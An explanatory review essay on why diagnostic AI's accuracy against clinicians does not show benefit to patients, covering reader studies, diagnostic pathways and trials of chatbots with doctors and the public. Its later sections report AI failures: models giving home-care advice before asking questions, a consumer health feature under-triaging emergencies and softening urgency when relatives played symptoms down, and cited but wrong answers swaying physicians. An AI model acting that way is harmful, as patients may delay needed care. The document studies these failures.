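# Diagnostic AI: why accuracy against clinicians does not show an effect on patients

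## What a reader comparison measures, and what lies between a test and a patient's outcome

Diagnostic AI is software that uses medical data about a person, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina, a heart tracing or a written account of symptoms, to produce a judgement about disease. Some systems answer yes or no. Others give a score, mark a suspicious spot on an image or list possible diagnoses. Researchers mostly test them by giving the software and doctors cases with known answers and comparing how many each gets right. The software often does well. Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues (2026) report in *The accuracy–utility gap* that it has repeatedly matched experts under controlled conditions in digital pathology, where pathologists read tissue samples from scanned slides.

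But a correct answer helps a patient only if someone sees it and acts on it, the patient turns up for the next step, and there is a treatment that works better when started at that point. Testing how well software reads cases takes a different kind of study from testing whether people live longer or better when a clinic uses it. Battiato and colleagues treat accuracy as a property of a model tested in stated circumstances, and usefulness as a property of the whole arrangement of people, equipment and decisions around it.

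### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

The basic measures of accuracy all come from one table. In an invented group of 10,000 people, 100 have a disease, and a test gives everyone a positive or negative result.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 (true positives) | 990 (false positives) | 1,070 |
| Test negative | 20 (false negatives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 8,930 |
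| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 8,910 out of 9,900, or 90%. Each measure uses only one column, so arithmetically neither depends on how common the disease is. A flagged patient wants to know the chance of being ill, which comes from the top row. Of the 1,070 people with a positive result, only 80 are ill, about 7.5%. That figure depends heavily on how common the disease is. If half of the 10,000 had it, the same test would flag 4,000 ill people and 500 healthy ones, and 89% of those flagged would be ill.

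Most AI systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

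The area under the curve is a useful summary, but a clinic has to work at one threshold, where two readers with the same area can perform quite differently. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared licensed software with radiologists' routine readings in 959 patients. The area was 0.763 for the software and 0.739 for the radiologists, a difference that chance could easily produce. At the usual cut-off, a score of 3 or more on the five-point PI-RADS scale for grading suspicion, the software had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 37.2%, compared with 96.0% and 20.9% for the radiologists. Of the patients, 830 had significant cancer and 129 did not, so the software missed about 39 more cancers and raised about 21 fewer false alarms. Which reading is better depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, and the area under the curve does not measure that.

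Measuring accuracy requires knowing which patients are really ill. The reference standard is the method whose result a study treats as the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy or follow-up over time. *Evaluation of diagnostic procedures* warns that completely certain standards are rare and that even biopsies can fail. Sometimes the standard is the judgment of other doctors. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) uses a public set of chest X-ray readings that treats the average probability given by five expert radiologists as the truth for each patient and each abnormality. Software that makes the same mistakes as such a panel can still score perfectly against it.

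Other studies fill the gaps with assumptions. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a validation of prostate software on 252 UK patients, counted anyone with a negative scan and no biopsy as free of cancer. That was probably right for most of them, since about 90% also had a low reading on a blood-based marker of risk. But if a radiologist missed a cancer and the patient had no biopsy, the study would record a correct reading for the radiologist and a false alarm for any software that spotted the tumour. Shortcuts can also bias results in a test's favour. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, start from the observation that studies with weak methods can overestimate a test's accuracy.

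### How a reader comparison works

A reader comparison gives software and clinicians the same stored cases and scores both against the reference standard. In a closely related design, clinicians read the cases with and without the software's help. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, describes the usual form in detail. This form is very common. Every study in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of AI help with finding lung nodules on CT scans, uses it.

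The organisers of a reader comparison begin by collecting old cases. Disease is rare in most settings where doctors look for it, so a random sample would contain too few ill people to measure sensitivity precisely. The organisers therefore add more, which is called enrichment. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), on AI for lung cancer screening, used one test set in which 2.6% of people had cancer, fairly close to the rate in a screening programme, another at 6.1%, and a subset at 28%. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. It also used still images, although the examination is normally viewed in motion, and included only one lesion per case, even when the patient had several. Some studies deliberately add unusually difficult cases, which the FDA calls a stress test.

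Enrichment doesn't change the formulas for sensitivity and specificity, but it may affect how readers perform. The FDA guidance tells companies to expect readers to perform differently than in practice when disease is more common in the study. A radiologist who sees cancer in every second case is presumably more alert than one who sees it once in a long morning. Enrichment also hides the burden of false alarms, as the jump from 7.5% to 89% in the invented example showed.

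Next, the clinicians read the cases. Statistical power is highest when every clinician reads every case. If the study also tests whether the software helps, each clinician reads the cases twice, once with the software and once without. When these readings take place in separate sessions, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between them so that clinicians don't rely on their memory of the cases.

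The reader usually works alone from the images, often with no clinical history, no earlier scan for comparison, no colleague to ask, and no option of repeating the scan in three months. Study designers choose these conditions, and their choices vary. In the data for *Beyond Size and Growth*, six radiologists graded one group of 460 people without seeing earlier scans and another group of 282 with them. For each case the reader commits to one answer, typically a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and a rating of suspicion. The organisers compute sensitivity and specificity from the decisions and draw the ROC curve from the ratings.

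In such a study, software and clinicians read the same cases, so neither has an easier mix of patients, and no patient is exposed to an untried tool. A good result shows that the images contain enough information for the software to tell ill patients from healthy ones at least as well as these readers did on these cases. A bad result is often reason enough to take the software no further. But the readers know that nobody's treatment depends on their answers, and the FDA guidance states that "it is difficult to duplicate the clinical environment in the laboratory".

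A large prostate MRI study, PI-CAI, gives some evidence of how much readers' working conditions matter. Saha, Bjartell and Huisman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, compared one AI system both with radiologists who read scans for the study and with the readings that radiologists had made in routine care. The software outperformed the study readers. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, a review, reports areas under the curve of 0.91 for the software and 0.86 for those readers, with the software finding 6.8% more significant cancers at the same specificity.

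The software's lead disappeared when it was compared with routine practice on a larger set of 1,000 cases. OR Manager (2024), a trade magazine, reports that sensitivity was about the same at 96.1%, and that specificity was 68.9% for the software and 69% for the radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* adds that the software did not meet the test of non-inferiority, which requires showing that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. In routine multidisciplinary practice, the radiologists had more information than the scan alone. The UK validation also compared the software with routine, team-supported readings, and the software again had no lead, with an area under the curve of 0.91 against 0.95 for the radiologists. The software counted as non-inferior there only because *AI-powered prostate cancer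 detection* allowed a margin of 10%.

### From a result to an outcome

Even with fully informed readers, a reader comparison would measure only the accuracy of diagnosis. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorts evidence about imaging into six levels. Level 1 is the technical quality of the images, and level 2, where reader comparisons belong, is the accuracy of their interpretation. Level 3 is a change in the referring doctor's thinking, level 4 a change in the plan for the patient, level 5 an effect on the patient's health, and level 6 the balance of costs and benefits for society. Success at each level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success at the next.

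Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a large collection of trials that had randomised patients to different tests and followed them through treatment. They described testing as the start of a process: someone gives the test, and a clinician considers the result, weighs it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, chooses a treatment and carries it out. The diagnostic pathway is the whole route from first test to treatment, including further tests, referrals and waiting. For an AI tool to benefit a patient, roughly six steps have to happen: the tool produces a usable result, a clinician sees and believes it, the clinician makes a different decision because of it, the patient completes a further test or referral, treatment starts, and the patient ends up better off for it.

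A test can fail to help a patient before its accuracy matters, if it cannot be done or gives no clear answer. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, point out that the two-by-two table has no place for these cases, and that many accuracy studies never report how often they happen. In one trial that Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe, doctors sent more chest-pain patients for angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, after an exercise heart tracing than after a stress ultrasound, because the tracing was more often inconclusive.

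Whether clinicians believe the software is harder to observe, but one hospital system recorded it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, taken while eight sites introduced software that flags such clots. Radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it reported no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of the positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking so closely. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both explanations open, and the two would mean very different things for patients. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others hardly any.

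Deaths within 30 days, 90 days and a year stayed roughly level after the software was introduced. This is weak evidence either way, because nobody randomised the patients and the number of scans rose by 16% over the period. Trust in the software helps patients only when the software is right. In an experiment that Battiato and colleagues cite, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, and in about 7% of consultations they changed a correct first judgement after wrong advice from an AI system.

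A clinician can accept a result as information and still not act on it. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial of positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that shows active tumour tissue. PET correctly identified patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to help, but the share of patients who avoided an operation to open the chest did not change, because surgeons still preferred to confirm the finding by their standard surgical procedure. Doctors also would not base treatment solely on a fast genetic test for telling viral from bacterial chest infections. They waited for the slower bacterial results, so treatment began no sooner.

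After the decision, the outcome still depends partly on the patient and the health service. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that a trial of AI screening should record whether people with positive results get a confirmatory examination, whether they start treatment when they need it, and how long both take. If these steps don't follow, a programme could find more disease and only increase the number of people who have a diagnosis but no care.

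The treatment then has to work, and work better because of when it was given. Patients with pulmonary embolism have much to gain from treatment. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give figures showing that more than 30% of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who are treated properly. In bladder cancer, every step from test to outcome has worked. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues report a trial in which doctors inspected the bladder under fluorescent light as well as white light. The doctors found and treated many more early tumours at the first diagnosis, and fewer of them came back.

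A test can also improve patients' health without being more accurate. The same review describes patients who caught pneumonia on a ventilator and whose doctors learned 2.8 days sooner which antibiotics would work. Those patients had fewer days of fever and spent fewer days on the ventilator. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues conclude that better accuracy is not always necessary for better health. This is probably compatible with the 1991 hierarchy, although the two seem to conflict. A test must provide some information to be useful, but it need not provide more than the existing test if it is faster, safer or easier to get.

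Testing also harms some patients. A false positive can lead to worry, a further scan or a biopsy for someone who was never ill, and some of those procedures carry their own risks. A true finding can also do harm. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues cite a trial in which people with lower back pain who had an X-ray later reported more pain and worse health than people who only saw a doctor, possibly because they attributed their pain to harmless irregularities on the film.

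Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. Accuracy studies cannot detect it because an overdiagnosed patient counts as a true positive. Rodger and colleagues give an example from clots in the leg veins. A strategy that added a blood test to ultrasound found 4% more clots than repeated ultrasound alone, but the patients did no better, most likely because the extra clots were small ones in the calf that did not matter. They also imagine a scanner that detects only the clots that do matter. Measured against the reference standard, an X-ray of the veins with injected dye, the scanner would appear insensitive because it missed the harmless clots, and hospitals might abandon it. Only a study that followed patients could show that it was the better test.

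Research on AI has so far concentrated on the early links in the chain from test to patient outcome. In *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) searched a decade of publications for evidence beyond technical performance. They excluded 389 that reported only technical performance and kept 33, of which 28 dealt with matters such as doctors' confidence, workflow and acceptance. Only one had observed an effect on how doctors managed patients. With AI advice, doctors in that study removed 84 of 190 harmless moles instead of 104, and still caught every melanoma. Avoiding those removals is a real benefit, but it does not show whether anyone lived longer.

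### Replacement, triage and addition

How a tool's accuracy affects patients also depends on where the tool sits in the pathway. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles for a new test, which also apply to AI with little difficulty.

Comparing software with clinicians is most relevant when the software's answer replaces the clinician's, but the comparison can still leave out other conditions a clinician would notice. A doctor who screens eyes for diabetic damage may also notice a swollen optic nerve, an example from Sullivan, and software built to find one disease may not report it.

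In triage, the new test comes before the existing one, and only people with a certain result go on to the existing test. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, are a short checklist, and patients who come out negative do not need an X-ray. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues stress that a triage test may be less accurate than the test it precedes and still be worth having, because it is simple or cheap. The relevant numbers are how many ill people it turns away and how many further tests it saves. Software that clears normal scans without a human reader would be triage in this strict sense. Software that only moves suspicious scans up the queue fits the definition less closely, since a radiologist still reads everything. It may save time, but Schmuelling and colleagues, in a study that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, found that reports reached doctors no faster nine months after a hospital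 had installed software to detect lung clots.

Software used as an addition works alongside the clinician or after them, so a study needs to measure how many extra true positives and false positives the two produce together compared with the clinician alone. The software's own sensitivity does not measure this, because a flag adds nothing if the radiologist dismisses it or had already seen the tumour.

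### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and come from no study. They show how the links combine.

Take the 10,000 people from the table, 100 of them ill, and replace the old test with an AI tool that has a sensitivity of 90% instead of 80%. Specificity stays at 90%. In a reader comparison this would be an excellent result. In the clinic the tool flags 10 more ill people than before, and the 990 false positives remain. Now suppose that doctors would soon have found half of those 10 anyway, with no harm from the delay. Clinicians act on 60% of the rest, 70% of those patients complete the further test, 80% of those start treatment, and treatment lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points:

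10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.168

So the better tool prevents about 0.17 deaths per 10,000 people tested, or about one per 60,000. This calculation combines accuracy figures with separate figures on decisions and treatment, which evaluators call linked evidence.

| Link | Assumed value | People left | Deaths averted if this link alone lost nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ill people flagged | 10 | 10 | |
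| Doctors would not soon have found them anyway | 50% | 5 | 0.34 |
| Clinician acts on the result | 60% | 3 | 0.28 |
| Patient completes the further test | 70% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| Patient starts treatment | 80% | 1.68 | 0.21 |
| Treatment prevents death | 10 points | 0.17 | |

Because the links multiply, the same proportional improvement in any of them has the same effect on the total, but some have more room to improve than others. Getting every remaining patient onto treatment would raise the total only from 0.17 to 0.21, whereas the total would double if the tool found only people whom doctors would otherwise never have found. The effect of treatment matters most because it can vary so widely. If it were 20 points, the total would double. If it were zero, because the disease responds just as well to treatment some months later or does not respond at all, the total would be zero even with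 a sensitivity of 100%.

Improving the pathway can also avert more deaths than improving the test. Suppose we keep the old test, and the same shares hold for the 80 people it already flags. Raising the share who complete the further test from 70% to 80% would avert about 0.19 deaths, slightly more than the AI tool does. Raising the share of results that clinicians act on from 60% to 80% would avert about 0.45.

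The false positives cancel out in this comparison only because specificity stayed the same. If it fell from 90% to 88%, there would be 198 more false positives, and at the same rates of action and completion, about 83 more healthy people would undergo the further test. If that test killed one person in 500, a deliberately high figure, the added deaths would offset nearly all of the gain.

A trial could hardly detect an effect of this size directly. People who would get the same result from both tests get the same treatment, so they contribute nothing to the comparison, as Bossuyt, Lijmer and Mol (2000) pointed out in *Randomised comparisons of medical tests* and Rodger and colleagues restate. In the example, if the new tool catches everyone the old test caught and raises the same false alarms, 9,990 of the 10,000 people would get the same result from both. If the disease kills 30 of the 100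 ill people under the old test, then by the standard formula a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need more than 160 million people in each group. This is partly why many trials instead measure a surrogate outcome, which stands in for one that matters to patients directly.

Bossuyt, Lijmer and Mol proposed giving everyone both tests and randomising only the people whose results disagree, to management by one result or the other. With the invented numbers, researchers would have to test about 23 million people to find the 23,000 or so they would follow. Rodger and colleagues also see a practical problem, because doctors and patients would know that the two tests conflicted, which could affect who agrees to take part and what treatment they get. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, describe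 a variant that avoids some of this, in which everyone has both tests and the doctor sees only one result, chosen at random.

They also note a weakness of the ordinary design, in which each patient has only one of the tests. When such a trial finds no effect, the reason could be that the tests differed too little, the doctors made poor use of the results, or the treatment did not work, and the design cannot separate these explanations. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest recording the steps between the test and the patient's outcome. The PET researchers had recorded them, so they could trace their null result to the surgeons' preferences rather than to the scan.

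Sullivan also concludes that the fair comparison is between the pathway with AI and the existing pathway, including how many people each one reaches. Suppose the AI tool has the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (90%) as the old test, so a reader comparison would find no difference. But the tool needs no specialist on site, so 5,000 more people get tested. Fifty of them are ill, and the tool flags 40. If the same shares as before complete each later step, this averts about 0.67 deaths, four times the gain from the more sensitive tool. People whom testing did not reach before may also find it harder to get to a hospital. If only half as many complete the further test, the figure falls to 0.34, still twice the gain from the more sensitive tool. Testing these people also produces 495 more false positives, among people who may have the most trouble getting a second test to clear them.

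## Language models tested alone and with the people who use them

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a written account of a patient and reply with a diagnosis or advice. Many tests of their medical ability use exam questions, which contain all the relevant facts at once. A doctor has to find those facts by asking questions and ordering tests, and a widely reported benchmark from Microsoft is designed to measure that skill too.

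### A benchmark that charges for tests

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. They also built a system to solve them, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. In its most accurate setting, the system diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, compared with an average of 19.9% for 21 physicians from the US and the UK.

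Each exercise opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The player, human or software, can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. At first the gatekeeper answered "not available" if the published case did not mention a test, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track, so it now invents a plausible result. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies found eight that looked questionable and none that gave the diagnosis away. Another model scores the final diagnosis out of five, and a 4 is enough to count as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

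Every order also costs money. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and tests carry prices from a large US health system. The exercise therefore penalises a player who orders everything, which a one-answer benchmark does not. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone from a simple instruction, got 78.6% of the cases right but spent $7,850 per case. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 wrongly settled on antibiotic poisoning and spent $3,431, including the price of a brain scan. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

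The software reached 85.5% in an expensive setting, in which several simulated panels work on each case separately, at $7,184 a case. That is more than twice the $2,963 that the physicians spent. A cheaper setting still reached 79.9% for about $2,400, so the software's lead does not depend on spending more than the physicians. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the 85.5% covers all 304. This difference probably did not inflate the software's lead, since AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

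In the exercise, though, the only consequence of ordering a test is its price. A biopsy cannot cause bleeding, results come back at once, and nobody gets worse while waiting. Every patient is seriously ill. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system raises a false alarm, because the cases include no healthy people or minor complaints. A doctor or system that always suspected a rare disease would do well on these cases and presumably badly in a family doctor's office, where most headaches have no serious cause.

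In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy criticize the comparison with physicians. They object that the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult, that 21 generalists are too few to represent the profession, and that the journal chooses cases because they are atypical. Nori and colleagues banned outside help because the cases are online, and a physician could have found the answers with a search engine. Some search engines also now show AI summaries that might give hints. The researchers also wanted to measure what physicians could do unaided.

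This is a good reason to block search engines, but a weaker one for preventing generalists from consulting specialists, as they normally would about such a patient. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison. The 20% is best read as generalists' accuracy on exceptionally hard cases when they work alone and from memory for about 12 minutes per case. A hospital should do considerably better for patients with these diseases, although the study did not measure how much better.

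### Members of the public using the same models

The gatekeeper knows the whole file and answers in clinical language, but a sick person at home often does not know which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people consult the models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that could come up in daily life, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

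The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, imagined themselves in a scenario, chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers.

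When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which works out to a little under half of its answers. All four groups chose the right action about equally often, in roughly 43% of cases.

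| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Relevant condition comes up in the chat | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) | Model alone picks the right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 | 55.5% |
| Control group | | | 0.55–0.67 | |

The transcripts show that information was lost in two places, the first being when users described their symptoms to the model. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the chats, compared with 95% when the model had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 chats and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and the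 model answered only what they asked.

The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, although the place was not central to the case. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the models correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss, which was larger, occurred between the chats and the users' final answers. A relevant condition came up in 69% of the chats but in only about a third of the final answers, so at least half of the useful suggestions were lost. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which only 34% were correct, and users had little to help them tell which to believe. Of the conditions that users went on to list, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

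Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). That fits the results for naming conditions well, but it fits the results for choosing an action less well. The action probably matters more to patients, who can go to hospital without knowing the name of their disease. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time. For Llama 3, the difference in choice of action between the model alone and people using it was small enough to be due to chance.

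Bean and colleagues also checked whether two tests without human participants could have predicted these results. The first was a set of 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, the models scored above 80% on the exam while the people using them scored below 20%. The second test replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard. This calls for some caution about any test in which software plays the patient, including the one with Microsoft's gatekeeper.

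The study was artificial in some ways. Nobody was in pain or frightened, which may have made participants careless. But they could read the important symptoms in the scenario, which a real patient may not have noticed, and this should have made the task easier. It is therefore hard to say whether the results overstate or understate how well real patients would do. The models are also old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024.

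### Doctors using chatbots on written cases

Doctors know which facts matter, but the first well-known trial gave little sign that this helps them use a language model well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let a randomly chosen group use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

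Perhaps the physicians wrote poor prompts, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first idea. The trial did not test these explanations. The type of task may also matter. In another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage a patient. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, and they took about two minutes longer per case.

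Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the diagnostic cases and GPT-4 from the 2024 trial but changed how clinicians worked with the model. They did not train it further. Instead, they wrote long instructions for it to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, show where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians pasted in the whole written case, so the facts the system received did not depend on how well they phrased a question. One group saw the software's analysis before answering, and the other saw it afterwards.

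Clinicians with only their usual resources scored 75%. Those who saw the software's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance. The software alone scored 87% on average, with a median of about 90%, and was not clearly better than the clinicians who used it. Because a 2024 test with the same cases and scoring had shown almost no gain, Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the way the exchange between clinician and software was designed.

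That is probably at least partly right, but the evidence is less direct than it looks. No separate group worked without AI. The 75% is the second-opinion group's score before they saw the software's view, so their rise to 82% also includes whatever they gained from a second look at the case. Comparing 85% with 75% is safer because the groups were randomly assigned. The comparison with 2024 is across two trials with different participants, of whom 32% had never used generative AI in the earlier trial and 8% in the later one. A trial that randomised clinicians between the plain chatbot and the redesigned one would separate the effect of the design from that of practice with AI.

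The order of the exchange affected the software too. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, the software's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the software went first, even though it had been told to disregard the clinician's answers. A second opinion that copies the first is worth less than it seems, and clinicians who see their own diagnoses repeated may take them as confirmation. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the second-opinion cases and fell in 12.

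All of these trials graded written answers to written cases. Testing whether such help changes anything for real patients requires trials in clinics, such as those in Kenya and Nigeria.

### Newer models, similar losses

The studies described so far tested GPT-4 and models of about the same age. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), with results added in 2026, used GPT-5.4. Its 100 cases came from messages in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice, with details altered for privacy. Each of 101 US physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans written with access to AI scored higher than those written without it, even though some physicians barely used it. The AI-assisted plans still scored below those the leading models produced alone.

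The chat logs show that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate step that the physician then left out of the plan, much as members of the public left out suggestions from their chats. Physicians who used it exchanged only 1.8 rounds of messages on average. Wu and colleagues calculate that if these physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations, appropriate and inappropriate, to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the model's. Some of the missing steps may be ones the physicians would have taken anyway. The scoring counted a step as missing unless the plan stated it, and a busy doctor may not write down routine counselling or a follow-up visit. A longer plan could therefore score better without the patient getting better care.

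Doctors can also accept wrong answers from a language model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then answered them again after seeing the answers of an assistant that ran on Llama 4 Scout and cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

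Most of the harmful changes came when a citation seemed to support the assistant's wrong answer. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians decided what counted as support. Physicians already inclined to accept an answer may be more likely to think its sources support it, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

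The newer evidence on patients is more limited. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using four cases that open with a vague, misspelt message. In one, the patient mentions vomiting and blames food poisoning, and only later reveals a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection, which together suggest a dangerous complication of diabetes. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, so a patient who stopped reading there might not seek care.

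Adding a short instruction to ask questions first reduced the 9 to 0, but the models could still miss the right question. In a version where a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. Every model recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. Twelve first replies to four invented patients cannot show how often this happens in real use, but they show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to ask the question needed to use it.

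### What a stronger model could fix

Some of the public's losses come from the models' own errors, which better models should reduce. These errors are clearest in advice on what to do. OpenAI launched a health feature for consumers in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) examined how urgently it sends people to care. Hua and colleagues report that it directed more than half of the emergencies to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, when they needed an emergency department. Its advice on borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgency, when family or friends played the symptoms down. These errors were the software's own, because the test did not rely on users to pass on the facts. A better model could also give more consistent replies to similar messages and list fewer wrong conditions.

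More exam knowledge alone is unlikely to improve results with users much. heise online's *Medicine* reports scores of 97.4% for Gemini, 94.2% for GPT-5.2 and 90.2% for Claude on MedQA, the set of exam questions that Bean and colleagues found to be a poor guide to those results. Models have more room to improve early in a consultation, when few facts are known. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2026 study in which 21 models, including GPT-5, reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing possible diagnoses.

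Developers can also design chatbots to ask good questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that asks for context before it answers. In a randomised, blinded comparison, people rated it as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. But people can like a conversation that leads them to the wrong decision, so these ratings don't show that the chatbot improved their decisions.

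Suppose a better model asked such good questions that a relevant condition came up in 95% of chats, the rate the 2024 models achieved when given the full scenario. If users still included only half of those conditions in their final answers, about 48% of the answers would include one, roughly the same as for people who had no chatbot. To do much better, the model would also have to convey its advice better, perhaps by naming one likely explanation and one clear action where the older models gave a list. A shorter and more accurate list would probably raise the share that users keep, but only a test with real users could show by how much.

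Other losses would remain no matter how much medical knowledge the model had. It cannot press on a painful abdomen or use a symptom that the patient has not noticed or will not mention. It also has no effect on a physician who never opens it, or on a patient who gets the right advice but decides to delay care.

As a model becomes more accurate, people who have seen it be right many times have less reason to check it, and Wu and colleagues warn that the remaining errors may then be harder to catch. Doctors could close the gap between the model alone and the doctor using it by copying the model's answer, but they would then stop contributing the steps that the model misses. In the GPT-5.4 trial, those steps were part of what would have made the combined plans better than either the doctor's or the model's.

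## Heart disease algorithms in three randomised trials

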